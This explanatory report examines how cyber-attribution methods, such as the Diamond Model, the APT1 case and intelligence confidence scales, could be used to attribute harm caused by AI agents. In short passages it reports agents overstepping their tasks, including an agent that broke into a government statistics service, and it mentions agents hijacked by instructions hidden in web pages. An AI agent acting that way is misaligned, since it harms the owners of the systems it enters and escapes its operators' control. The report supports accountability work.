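# Cyber attribution as a template for attributing harm to AI agents

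## What is cyber attribution, and what does an AI agent add to the problem?

Cyber attribution means deciding who or what was responsible for a harmful act on a computer system, and stating how sure one is of the answer. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) calls the question "who did it?" as old as crime and punishment. Police forces and intelligence agencies do this work, as do threat-intelligence firms, which study intrusions across many victims and group them by likely actor. Private bodies make most public attributions. *Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution*, by Grindal, Kuerbis and colleagues, examined 82 incidents from 2016 to early 2018 that the Council on Foreign Relations had listed as state-sponsored. Somebody had publicly named a culprit in 70 of them. In 48 of those 70, only private actors had done so, mostly security companies and news organisations.

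The first clue is often a network address, the number that tells the internet where to deliver data. Every packet of data carries the addresses of its sender and its destination. A sender can falsify its own address, but then the replies won't reach it, so an intruder who wants anything back from the victim's computer generally has to use a working one. For this reason, *Untangling Attribution* (Clark and Landau, 2010) considers addresses a better starting point than their reputation suggests.

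An address identifies a machine, but investigators must separately establish who owns it and where it is, and even a perfect trace does not show who was using it. Careful intruders also work through chains of other people's computers, often in several countries, and investigators may need new legal permission for each one. Lin notes in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016) that an internet company may keep its record of which customer had which address only briefly, or may put many customers behind a single address.

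How much this matters depends on the investigator's goal. A company trying to stop a flood of junk traffic needs the addresses of the attacking machines immediately, while a prosecutor who wants to put the person behind it on trial needs a name but has more time to find it.

### The levels of an answer

Rid and Buchanan divide attribution into three levels. The tactical level concerns how the intrusion happened, including which machines the intruder used, which files they touched and what software they left behind. Forensic evidence can often settle these questions. The operational level concerns what kind of operation it was and what kind of actor could have mounted it. Analysts consider whether the intrusion belongs to a longer campaign, how much skill and preparation it took and the political context at the time, and they compare rival hypotheses. The strategic level concerns who is responsible,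 why they did it and what response would be appropriate.

Uncertainty tends to grow from the technical level to the strategic one. Malicious code rarely reveals a motive, and a strategic conclusion can involve a good deal of assumption and judgement. Investigations don't always start with technical evidence, since an intelligence report about a foreign government's plans may lead technicians to look for an intrusion that nobody has noticed. Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution is a matter of degree, whereas much of the earlier debate treated each case as either solved or unsolvable. Analysts therefore attach a confidence level to their conclusions.

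Lin divides the question differently, by whether the answer is a machine, the person who pressed the keys, or the party ultimately responsible, on whose behalf that person acted. More facts may be enough to identify the machine and the person, but identifying the responsible party is partly a matter of law and policy, because someone has to decide which connections make a party responsible. If a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian criminal gang attacks an American computer from Greece, one could argue for blaming any of several parties, and Lin finds no settled convention for choosing among them.

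The two schemes only partly overlap. Lin's machine belongs to Rid and Buchanan's tactical level, and his responsible party belongs to their strategic level. The person at the keyboard falls somewhere in between, and Rid and Buchanan value that person mainly as a link to an organisation.

Investigators can answer the question at one level of attribution but not at the next, as an invented case shows. A freight company in Rotterdam discovers that someone has copied its confidential price list. The logs point to an address in Leeds, which belongs to a dental practice. The dentist knows nothing about it. Investigators examine the reception computer and find that it was only passing on commands from a rented server in Warsaw, where the session began. They now know which machines the intruder used and what the intruder took.

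They do not yet know who was using the server. The hosting company's records name a customer, Marek, but a thief with his password would have left the same records. Suppose they then settle the question by finding that Marek offered the list for sale from his own phone the next morning and had discussed it with a friend the day before. Similar thefts from two other freight companies suggest a commercial operation, so they also understand the operational side fairly well.

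Marek, however, is a freelancer who does jobs for a data broker, and one of the broker's clients is a rival freight company. The rival may have ordered the theft, the broker may have guessed that the rival would pay, or Marek may have thought of it himself. The computers in Leeds and Warsaw may hold no trace of the answer. Grindal and colleagues describe the same difficulty with states: even when investigators have clearly identified a person, the forensic evidence may not show whether that person was an employee or a contractor, or was following instructions at all.

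### Model, harness, provider, operator

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, which pursues a task through many actions with little human direction. It takes a step, looks at the result and chooses the next step, whereas a chatbot answers and waits for the next question. NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes agents similarly in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), as at least one generative AI model plus software that equips the model with tools for "a range of discretionary actions". The word "discretionary" matters for attribution because it means that the person who sets the task leaves some of the choices open.

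The model is the trained program at the centre of an AI agent. It takes in text and produces text, and it needs other software to open a file or visit a website.

The harness, which some engineers call a scaffold, is the software that lets a model act as an agent. It gives the model its instructions, carries out the actions the model calls for, returns the results and decides when to stop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that testing "an agent" means testing the harness and the model together. *How good is your harness?*, a statistical study of agents' scores on a benchmark called Terminal-Bench 2.0, found that choosing the best harness improved results about as much as choosing the best model. Some harnesses also accept models from any company, according to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*. Identifying an agent therefore means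 identifying both its model and its harness, and an investigator who recognises the harness may still not know the model.

Most capable agents use a model run by an outside company, the model provider. The agent sends each request to the provider over the internet, and the provider can log the request, the reply, the time and the customer's account. The provider does not see what the agent then does elsewhere, while the victim sees the harmful actions but not the account behind them. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) treats this split as the core of the problem. Its proposed remedy assumes that a provider's logs group requests into sessions. That may be optimistic, because Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company has no reliable way to do this for customers who build their own agents on its models. And if someone runs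 a model on their own hardware, no outside provider holds any log.

The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent. The operator gives it a task and instructions, chooses its tools and holds the account with the provider. (In older writing on cyber attacks, "operator" means the hacker at the keyboard.) An operator may act for a sponsor, such as a state. The provider and operator are usually different parties, but OpenAI was both in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the agents came from OpenAI's own tests.

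### Three explanations for the same traces

Suppose Marek had an agent running on the Warsaw server that night to find out what freight companies charge between Rotterdam and Gdańsk. In the morning, the agent has the stolen price list. There are three competing explanations.

Marek may have directed the agent to steal the list. If so, the agent was his tool, and the investigation continues much as before, to the broker and the rival company. How much an operator leaves to the agent can vary. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* separates systems that mainly assist a human operator from systems that plan and carry out an operation from start to finish. An operator who only supplies a criminal goal has directed the crime as surely as one who supervises each step.

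The agent may also have acted uninstructed. In that case, Marek wanted published prices, and when the agent found none, it entered a database that he had neither told nor expected it to enter. According to Chocron and colleagues, this can happen when the agent misreads its goal, when the operator sets up the task badly, or when the agent, over a long run, arrives at intermediate goals that nobody specified. NIST also counts among the security risks of agents that a model may pursue misaligned objectives even if nobody has tampered with it. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* describes a case from June 2026 in which an OpenAI agent looking for figures on healthcare spending broke into an Australian government statistics service. "Uninstructed" means that the operator neither ordered nor intended the action. The operator may still be at fault for choosing the task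 or the tools carelessly.

The remaining possibility is an impersonator, a person or program that makes its activity look like that of another agent, operator or group. Someone may have stolen Marek's credentials and run an agent in his name. A human intruder may have imitated an agent's way of working, hoping people would blame the theft on a malfunction. Joe Saunders, head of the security company RunSafe, says in IT Brew's *AI is complicating cyber attribution* that convincing imitation used to take considerable expertise and that AI can now supply some of it. This is plausible, but it is a vendor's expectation and no measurements support it yet.

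Hijacking makes these distinctions harder to draw. If Marek's agent committed the theft because it followed a stranger's instructions hidden in a web page, then a person ordered the theft even though Marek did not. Showing that the operator gave no order is therefore not enough to show that the idea arose in the agent.

### The assumption that an agent breaks

Lin's middle level is a human being pressing keys, though in the version of *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* published in Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*, the perpetrator is only "often" such a human being. Much of the method depends on the perpetrator being human. Investigators read an intruder's commands as a person's decisions and infer from them what that person wanted. Rid and Buchanan give the example of following an intruder from computer to computer to learn what the intruder was after. Lin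 observes that some behaviour is so unlikely to be accidental that investigators presume malice.

An agent weakens both inferences. Its commands may form a purposeful sequence even when a person chose only the task. The log shows what the agent was working towards, but the operator may have wanted something else. An agent's behaviour also varies between runs, so the same instruction can lead to different acts. If investigators repeat Marek's instruction and the agent behaves well, they learn little about what happened on the night of the theft.

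How often a person is involved in each step an agent takes varies widely. Anthropic studied its programming agent, Claude Code, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Newer users turned off all approvals in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. The typical stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. In a wider sample of actions by customers' agents, 73 percent appeared to involve a human in some way. These figures are almost a year old and cover only one company's models, but they suggest that investigators cannot assume either that a person decided on a given action or that no one did.

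Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) write in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* that the existing rules on cyber operations in armed conflict also presume a human decision-maker at the point of attack. An autonomous system can carry out the attack but cannot form a criminal intention, and a human may have decided to deploy it long before the act, which lets a commander deny knowing what it would do. Malik and colleagues therefore ask separately whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and they insist that answering one question does not answer the next. They are writing about weapons that states deploy on purpose, where somebody authorised an attack of some kind, whereas in Marek's case possibly nobody authorised one.

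Human subordinates can also exceed their orders. Lin discusses a naval captain who fires a missile without authority. His government would have to show that he acted alone. It could produce his orders and the ship's message traffic, let foreign investigators question him, or put him on trial. An AI agent's operator can produce the agent's instructions and any record of the run. But questioning the agent is less useful than questioning the captain, because a model's later account of its actions is simply more output, and only the people who built the agent or set it running could be put on trial.

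## How do investigators get from traces to a named actor?

Investigators of a computer intrusion usually start without a suspect. They collect the traces, look for similar intrusions, and group related ones into an activity cluster, a set of intrusions that seem to share an unidentified actor. They keep a provisional label on the cluster while they gather evidence and test other explanations. Eventually they may merge it with a known actor or give it its own name, which can take years.

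Investigators work mostly from indicators, which are single technical traces such as an address, a file or an account name. They find these in the victim's logs, in software the intruder left behind and in public records such as domain name registrations.

### The Diamond Model

Many firms organise these traces with the scheme in *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013). It treats each step of an intrusion as an event with four corners: the adversary, the capability (tools and techniques), the infrastructure (servers, addresses, domain names and accounts) and the victim. The adversary corner can cover both the person who carries out the intrusion and the "customer" who benefits from it. In the Rotterdam case, these would be Marek and perhaps the rival freight company.

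Analysts fill in what they know about each corner and give each entry its own confidence value. Most corners start empty, and the adversary is usually the hardest to fill. The basic diagram has no line between the victim and the adversary, because the victim sees only the tools and the infrastructure. Analysts use the lines that do exist to decide where to look next, which they call pivoting. For example, an analyst might find a domain name inside a malicious program, look up what else the same customer registered, and then search for other victims whose computers contacted those domains.

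To group events, they first decide what question the grouping should answer. Finding intrusions by the same adversary requires different features from finding programs by the same author. They then choose the relevant features and give each a weight of up to 1. Caltagirone and colleagues write the whole operation as a function:

AGC(PR, FV, ET) → {AG1, AG2, …, AGn}

PR is the question, FV is the list of weighted features, ET is the set of recorded events and chains of events, and each AG is a resulting group. In the paper's worked example, chains of events belong together only if they follow the same three-step process and share both an address and an identical file. Applied to 17 events and chains, this rule produces three groups and leaves three items ungrouped. The paper gives no general grouping function and leaves each organisation to define its own. The notation makes an analyst's choices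 explicit, but they still rest on judgement.

The Rotterdam theft shows why several overlaps are much stronger evidence than one. Suppose a freight company in Hamburg also finds a connection from the Warsaw server. This overlap in infrastructure proves little, because the hosting company has many customers and someone else may have rented the server after Marek. But if, as in Rotterdam, the intruder also used a copying program that nobody has seen anywhere else and took only a price list, the thefts overlap on infrastructure, capability and victim.

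To illustrate with invented numbers, one unrelated theft in 10 might share the server by chance, one in 50 the program, and one in 5 the interest in freight prices. If these overlaps are independent, only one unrelated theft in 2,500 would share all three. But if a criminal shop sells the program together with space on the Warsaw server, everyone who buys the program also gets the server, and the figure rises to one in 250.

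Caltagirone and colleagues warn that a public tool or a shared hosting company can lead analysts to add an unrelated intrusion to a group. The intrusion's features then become part of the group's definition, which leads analysts to add more unrelated intrusions, so they need to redraw their groups from time to time. *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution* (Collier and Ronis, 2023) gives the example of "Winnti", a name that gradually lost its meaning as different security organisations applied it using inconsistent methods.

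### How three firms decide when to use a name

Three firms have published their rules for moving from a cluster to a name. Unit 42, the threat-intelligence team at Palo Alto Networks, described its framework in July 2025. TrendAI, a business unit of the security company Trend Micro, published its *Threat Attribution Framework*. Mandiant, which Google now owns, uses "UNC" ("uncategorised") clusters.

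| | Unit 42 | TrendAI | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional label | CL for a cluster, then TGR for a temporary group | SHADOW | UNC |
| Weighing evidence | Default scores, which analysts may change | Fixed scores | Three grades of link to a known group |
| Requirement for a name or merger | Several items at every corner of the Diamond | Lasting evidence at several corners, with rivals ruled out | Enough overlap in Mandiant's own data |

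Unit 42 usually wants at least two related events before it creates a cluster, and its analysts must write down why the link is more than coincidence. If two banks receive the same malicious file and a public blog post connects it to a suspected campaign, the team can create a cluster even if nobody knows who sent the file. The team normally watches the activity for at least six months before declaring a temporary group, although a major incident that yields a lot of good data can shorten the wait.

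A group can stay at this stage even when analysts know a good deal about it. Unit 42's *The Shadow Campaigns* describes a group that compromised organisations in 37 countries within a year. Unit 42 judged with high confidence that the group was state-aligned and worked from Asia, but still called it TGR-STA-1030.

Both Unit 42 and TrendAI score evidence with a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information, where A1 is best. TrendAI gives a custom program for loading malware A2, but a single internet address D4 because many people may use it. Its analysts cannot change these scores during a case, so they must build confidence by adding evidence. Unit 42 also starts an address at 4 for credibility, but an analyst can improve the score if, for example, the address appears inside a malicious program that is actively communicating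 with it. Fixed scores help different analysts reach the same result, but they can undervalue a distinctive address. Neither firm's account includes data on how often its method gives the right answer.

Before TrendAI names an actor, its analysts build the strongest alternative explanation they can. If the evidence cannot rule it out, they may not raise their confidence. The technique, analysis of competing hypotheses, comes from Richards Heuer of the CIA. In the Hamburg case, one hypothesis is that Marek committed both thefts, and another is that two thieves bought from the same criminal shop. The shared program and server fit both equally well, so finding more copies of the program would not help. A payment from Marek's bank account for the server on both nights would help, because it fits only the first hypothesis. Both TrendAI and Unit 42 then have a review board examine each case.

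Mandiant's approach lets it publish details about an actor before it has identified them. It released details about the actor behind the SolarWinds compromise, in which intruders reached many organisations through one supplier's software, under the label UNC2452 soon after the compromise was discovered in 2020, so defenders could use the indicators while the investigation continued. According to Collier and Ronis, Mandiant merged UNC2452 with APT29, a group it already knew, many months later. Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution* sets out three grades for such links: "confirmed" requires full confidence, "suspected" moderate or high confidence, and "possible" only low confidence.

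A merger can take much longer. Unit 42 described a malicious program called Bookworm in 2015. In 2023 it assigned that activity to a cluster and linked it to a group called Stately Taurus, and in 2025 it completed the link between Bookworm and the group.

Names from different firms are rarely exact synonyms. According to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' techniques, one organisation's definition of a group may only partly overlap with another's, since each firm sees different victims. The names also convey different information. TrendAI's names indicate a group's motive and avoid national symbols. In July 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) replaced numbered names such as APT29 with two-word names whose second word often indicates a country. APT29 became ICE RELIC, where RELIC stands for Russia. Google still uses the UNC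 label for clusters at an early stage.

### What each kind of evidence is worth

The value of an overlap depends on how easily another actor could share, buy or copy the evidence. It also depends on whether the evidence comes from a human at the keyboard, since an AI agent may now be doing the work. One can mostly only reason about this from how each kind of evidence arises.

Intruders rent servers for short periods, and the next customer may get the same address. Infrastructure is therefore more useful as evidence when investigators can find out who pays for it and manages it. Zeltser's *Six Signals for Threat Attribution* cites the American indictment of twelve Russian military-intelligence officers over the intrusion at the Democratic National Committee. Prosecutors found that the same pool of cryptocurrency paid for the servers and related domains, and that the same hosting served both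 the intrusion and the false personas that released the stolen files. Infrastructure evidence works even without a human at the keyboard, because an AI agent also needs an address to work from and usually someone to pay for it.

Tools vary more in their value as evidence. Anyone can download a public hacking tool, and criminals sell others. In *APT1* (2013), a report on a Chinese espionage group, Mandiant considers a widely available tool useless as evidence by itself. A custom program not seen elsewhere is much stronger evidence, although Mandiant says it is also generally insufficient alone. Groups lend each other custom programs, and a forger can copy telltale code as a false flag. A program shows its author's habits whether a human or an AI agent runs it, so tools can still be evidence when no human is at the keyboard. But an agent that writes new tools for every job would leave investigators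 less to compare.

Tradecraft, an actor's habitual way of working, should be harder to change than an address. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) examined how distinctive it is. Only 52 of the 152 groups in MITRE's catalogue (34 percent) had a technique that no other group there used. Software was more distinctive, with 73 percent of groups using some that no other group did, but that figure fell to 24 percent in Malpedia, a larger collection covering 800 groups. Even after combining both collections and adding information from thousands of published reports, the researchers found nothing unique for 64 percent of groups.

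This is a demanding test, because common habits can form a distinctive combination. Catalogues also omit details such as exact commands and settings, which Unit 42 examines before declaring a temporary group. Many obscure groups have few reports about them, so the catalogues may be missing some of their distinctive habits. Still, investigators cannot count on finding a signature technique, and an imitator can learn a group's known habits from the same public reports. Tradecraft's value as evidence depends partly on having a human at the keyboard, because an agent's habits may come from a model and harness that many unrelated operators also use.

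Working hours and language settings can suggest where an intruder lives. The U.S. Department of Justice (2014), in its indictment of five Chinese officers, described domains that typically became active when business hours began in Shanghai and went inactive at lunchtime, in the evening and over the weekend. An office schedule kept up for years is harder to fake than a keyboard setting, which anyone can change in seconds. Even a genuine schedule only narrows the search to people who share those hours, and all of China uses one time zone. Working hours are much weaker evidence when an AI agent does the work, because it can run at any hour, although the times when someone starts it may still follow an office day.

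Targeting means the choice of victims and of what to take from them. Zeltser gives the example of Salt Typhoon, a group whose targets included telecommunications, government, transport, lodging and military networks. Those targets would interest an intelligence service more than a gang that steals from online shops. But several governments may want the same information, and an imitator can choose victims that fit another group. Targeting can still reveal an operator's aims when an AI agent carries out the attack, provided the operator chose the victim. If the agent chose the victim without instructions, the choice may reveal nothing about those aims.

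Intruders also make mistakes, such as reusing a nickname, repeating a typing error or leaving their account name inside a file. The journalist Brian Krebs followed the name "Judische" through years of posts on criminal forums and found the same person using the name "Waifu" on Telegram and Discord. According to Zeltser, that trail contributed to an arrest in Canada over the extortion of customers of the data company Snowflake. But criminals steal and sell accounts, so the person behind a name can change. Most of these mistakes depend on a human, because an agent has no private life to mix up with its work. The human may have made the mistake while setting up the agent, however, rather than during the intrusion.

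Secret intelligence includes intercepted messages, informants and records that police obtain with a warrant. DomainTools, a company that sells data about internet domains, notes in a paper that private firms usually lack these sources and that the law often forbids them from trying to get them. Such evidence is difficult for outsiders to copy, if only because they do not know what the investigators can see, but the public generally cannot check it. It can exist even when no human was at the keyboard, though it often depends on a human who knew about the plan. If an AI agent acts without instructions, there may be no order to intercept.

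### From a pattern of behaviour to a person or state

DomainTools places attribution on a continuum. Behavioural attribution, at one end, groups intrusions by how they were carried out, without identifying who was behind them. General attribution, such as "linked to China", lies in between. Primary attribution, at the other end, names an organisation or a person and usually requires secret intelligence or legal powers.

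DomainTools is most critical of the middle level, naming a country. A country contains many groups with different aims, so a defender learns little about what to expect from the country's name alone. Analysts who lack the evidence to name an organisation may also be tempted to name a country instead. Even a well-supported name can become less reliable over time. If an indictment identifies the people behind one campaign, analysts can link a later, similar campaign to it, but they have less reason to think that the same people carried out both.

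Defenders disagree about the value of naming a country. Saha, Mattei and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners for *Expert Insights into Advanced Persistent Threats*, and they mostly cared more about what an intruder was likely to do than about who the intruder was. One said that identifying the country came last, if at all, because clients mainly wanted the intruders out of their networks. Another described defending a Ukrainian network. Russian intruders would probably try to destroy it, while Chinese intruders might stay in it quietly, so a defender who suspected both would want to stop the Russians first. Fifteen interviews cannot show how common either view is, but the Ukrainian example is a fair objection to DomainTools, because knowing the country is useful to a defender who already knows how its groups tend to behave.

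Collier and Ronis also distinguish how specific an attribution is from how confident investigators are in it. A firm may be highly confident that a Russian state sponsor was behind an operation but much less confident about which Russian group carried it out.

### APT1, from network addresses to Wang Dong

The APT1 case covered this whole continuum. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a skilled group that pursues its targets over a long period, often for a state. In 2010, Mandiant wrote that the Chinese government might be authorising such intrusions, but that nobody could determine how far it was involved. In February 2013, Mandiant named a particular military unit.

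At the tactical level, Mandiant linked intrusions at 141 organisations to one group. Over two years, it observed the intruders log in 1,905 times to servers they controlled. The logins came from 832 IP addresses, 817 of which traced back to China, and in 97 percent of the sessions the keyboard setting was simplified Chinese. Mandiant also identified 614 addresses from which the intruders communicated through relays, and all but one belonged to four blocks of addresses in Shanghai. One such address would have been weak evidence, but hundreds from the same few blocks are hard to explain as coincidence or as traces left by a rented server.

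The group's operations looked like those of a large espionage organisation. It kept its access to a victim for almost a year on average, and in one case for nearly five years. It took designs, business plans and executives' emails from companies in 20 industries, but Mandiant never saw it steal money or destroy property. Its targets included four of the seven industries that China's five-year plan had listed as strategic and emerging. From the number of servers and the volume of work, Mandiant inferred that the group employed at least dozens of intruders, supported by translators, programmers and industry specialists. That inference assumes that people did the work, and it would be much less safe today because a small team could run many intrusions with AI agents.

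At the strategic level, Mandiant compared APT1 with public information about Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army. Two of the four address blocks belonged to Pudong, the Shanghai district where the unit had its headquarters. The unit wanted staff with English and computer-security skills, and the state-owned China Telecom had provided it with special fibre-optic lines. Mandiant concluded that APT1 was Unit 61398. The only alternative it described was that a secret, well-funded organisation of Chinese speakers was doing the same work just outside the unit's gates.

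That alternative is easy to reject, but Mandiant could have considered more plausible ones. Contractors might have done some of the work, or another state body might have shared the unit's network. Mandiant acknowledges in its appendix that groups share tools and that one person may work for several groups. Mandiant therefore had stronger evidence for a state-supported group in Shanghai than for this particular unit.

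Mandiant also tracked three individuals, mainly through their mistakes. Someone calling himself UglyGorilla had asked on a Chinese military forum in 2004 whether China had "cyber troops". He used his email address from the forum to register a domain that the group later used. An account on a hacking site, under the same email address, was traced to the group's range of network addresses. On a site for programmers, an account named "uglygorilla" gave its owner's real name as Wang Dong. Each link was weak on its own, since anyone can adopt a nickname, but together they connected the person, the infrastructure and the location.

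In May 2014, a grand jury in Pennsylvania indicted five officers of Unit 61398, including Wang Dong, "also known as UglyGorilla". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of PLA officers* calls this the first American indictment of state-sponsored hackers. The U.S. Department of Justice listed some of the same domains as Mandiant, and added photographs of the men and an account of the unit's relations with Chinese companies. Prosecutors said that a state-owned company in trade litigation against some of the American victims had hired the unit to build a secret database of corporate intelligence. They said that another defendant, Wen Xinyu, hacked the American offices of the solar manufacturer SolarWorld about two weeks before an expected ruling in a trade case against Chinese competitors. The timing suggests a motive, but it cannot show who ordered the theft.

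The indictment supports Mandiant's conclusion, but it contains charges rather than a court's findings, and prosecutors wrote it after Mandiant had published, so the two accounts are not fully independent. It also does not settle who Mandiant's other two individuals were, because DOTA and SuperHard do not appear among the defendants' listed aliases. Mandiant had been unable to connect DOTA clearly to a real person. It thought SuperHard was a man called Mei Qiang, born in 1982, but had found several people online who matched that description.

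## How do analysts say how sure they are, and how often are they right?

Mandiant had better evidence that APT1 was a state-supported group in Shanghai than that it was Unit 61398. Most analysts use two measures to tell readers about such differences. Likelihood is how probable they judge a conclusion to be. The confidence level is how good they think the evidence and reasoning behind that judgement are.

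Suppose on the first morning in Rotterdam, investigators have only the hosting company's record that Marek rented the Warsaw server. Most people who rent a server use it themselves, so the investigators think it likely, perhaps 65 percent, that Marek was the intruder. But they have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on one record and they have not checked whether anyone stole his password. One more phone call could move their estimate to 10 or 95 percent.

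In another version of the case, Marek shares his computer and his accounts with his brother. After a month, the investigators have examined the computer, the bank records and both men's phones, and the evidence still points to Marek only a little more than to his brother. They still say 65 percent, but now with high confidence, because they have checked everything they can think of and do not expect the figure to change. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) similarly describes confidence as how sound and stable the basis for a likelihood is.

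The two measures are not fully independent. The National Intelligence University (2024), which trains American intelligence staff, gives an example using imaginary countries. An analyst can sensibly say, with moderate confidence, that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia. Saying with low confidence that Sylvania will almost certainly invade is nonsensical, because weak evidence cannot justify near certainty. An analyst can reasonably call an event likely with low confidence, but calling it almost certain with low confidence is usually a mistake.

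### What the words stand for

American intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. The directive ties each expression of likelihood to a range of percentages. The British "probability yardstick" does the same with somewhat different words and ranges.

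| US term | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
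| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The British bands have gaps between them, and none contains exactly 50 percent. British analysts use words because a figure such as 55 percent would look too precise for a judgement that seldom rests on quantitative data. But "likely" covers a wide range, so an American analyst who calls Marek the likely thief may believe there is a 45 percent chance that he is innocent. A conclusion that combines two uncertain judgements is also less likely to be true than either judgement alone. If there is a 70 percent chance that Marek is the thief and, assuming he is the thief, a 70 percent chance that he worked for the rival freight company, then the chance that he stole the list for the rival is only 49 percent.

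Some practitioners object to using these terms for attribution, and *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* (Garzoni, 2024) reports a debate about whether words designed for forecasts suit past events. But a probability can describe what investigators know about the past as well as the future. Marek either took the price list or he didn't, and investigators who don't know which can still say how likely it is that he did. The British yardstick explicitly covers past events.

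Confidence levels have much looser definitions. In American usage, moderate confidence generally means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but there is too little of it, or too little corroboration, for a higher rating. Low confidence generally means that the information is fragmentary, poorly corroborated or of doubtful credibility. Sophos, a security company, adapts an ODNI scale for its own reports in its *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*. For high confidence, it looks for consistent, high-quality reporting from several sources, few gaps and assumptions, and little potential for deception. Its analysts must also have considered alternatives and re-examined the security industry's long-held beliefs.

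British analysts choose a confidence level by assessing the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also state what uncertainty remains and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. For Marek, they might say that the hosting company's login records would show whether someone else had used his password. This is more useful than the word "low" alone because it tells the reader what to ask for next.

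In a paper finished in 2019 and released in 2024, the National Intelligence University criticized how American agencies use the levels. It pointed out that the directive never defined them. Most agencies agreed on high, moderate and low, and all put most weight on the quality of the sources. Only some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was, or whether someone might be deceiving them. Analysts also seemed to choose "moderate" by default. If so, readers may learn little from the word about a particular case.

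Senior officials were confused when one sentence gave both a likelihood and a confidence level. Under the 2015 directive, analysts must therefore put them in separate sentences: "Marek probably took the price list. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on one record." According to the university, the confusion continued after this change.

### Grading evidence and testing explanations

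Analysts have to judge each piece of evidence before they can judge a whole case. Unit 42 and TrendAI do this with letters and numbers from the Admiralty System. An unreliable source gets an E, and improbable information gets a 5. F and 6, which are easy to misread as the worst grades, mean that analysts can't tell how reliable the source is or whether the information is true. An anonymous message naming the thief would start as F6 and could turn out to be true.

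The two grades are separate because a source's reliability doesn't determine whether a particular item is true. A victim's own logs are normally a good source, and Unit 42 gives its own monitoring data an A by default. But its analysts lower the grade if they find signs that the intruder interfered with the logging.

The same grade can mean different things at different firms. Unit 42's number reflects whether other information supports the item, while TrendAI's reflects how strongly the item connects to the actor. A well-documented login from a shared server might therefore score well at Unit 42 and poorly at TrendAI, even if both firms agree on the facts.

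Even an A1 item may fit every suspect equally well, which is why firms such as TrendAI analyse competing hypotheses. Analysts list all the plausible explanations and important evidence, then take each item of evidence in turn and assess how well it fits each explanation. They set aside items that fit every explanation and look for items that conflict with some of them. They keep the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence in its favour. Finally, they check which items the result depends on and how it would change if one of those items were false.

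The table adds a third explanation for the Hamburg theft, a thief who used Marek's accounts.

| Evidence | Marek committed both thefts | Two customers of one shop | A thief used Marek's accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both intruders used the same unusual program | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Marek's bank account paid for the server on both nights | Fits | Hard to explain | Fits |
| Marek offered the Hamburg list for sale from his own phone | Fits | Hard to explain | Hard to explain |

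If analysts list only the first two explanations, the payment seems to prove the case against Marek. If they add the third, it no longer does, because a thief with his passwords would have left the same bank record. The method can make analysts compare the explanations they have listed, but it does not reveal any they have forgotten.

Under ODNI's directive, American analysts should similarly assess plausible alternatives, state the assumptions behind a judgement, and name the signs that would change their minds. Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, analysts should also include contradictory information where it significantly affects a judgement. These rules make mistakes easier for readers to find, but they do not guarantee a correct answer.

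### How good is the record?

*Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), from the research organisation RAND, reviewed a set of prominent international cyber incidents and found no standard method for assessing evidence and no universal measure of confidence. It described the practice of attribution as "diffuse and discordant". Some investigators never published a formal finding. For example, the US government had not publicly accused China of stealing millions of personnel records from its Office of Personnel Management, although many people believed China was responsible.

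Davis and colleagues chose their cases for variety, so the review cannot show how common these problems were. Microsoft sponsored the work and asked RAND to assess the idea of an independent attribution organisation, which looks more attractive if current practice is disorderly. But Grindal and colleagues separately reached a similar conclusion. They write that there is no internationally recognised forensic process with a level of confidence based on evidence, and that attribution usually rests on limited evidence and the reputation of whoever makes it.

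Practice has become somewhat more uniform since then. Unit 42 now follows the American intelligence agencies' standard for expressing likelihood, and several firms have published their rules. Firms still reach different conclusions, partly because their analysts use different sources and methods, as the consulting firm PwC explains. If two firms differ only in where they draw a group's boundaries, both may be right. But if one firm blames a criminal gang for an intrusion and another blames a foreign ministry, at least one has probably made a mistake or missed part of what happened.

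Some attributions have been wrong or needed correction. In 2007, Estonia's prime minister appeared to accuse the Russian government after investigators traced part of a flood of junk traffic to Russian state servers (Eichensehr, 2020). The defence minister later said that the internet addresses of Russian government offices were involved, but that this was not enough evidence of a government role.

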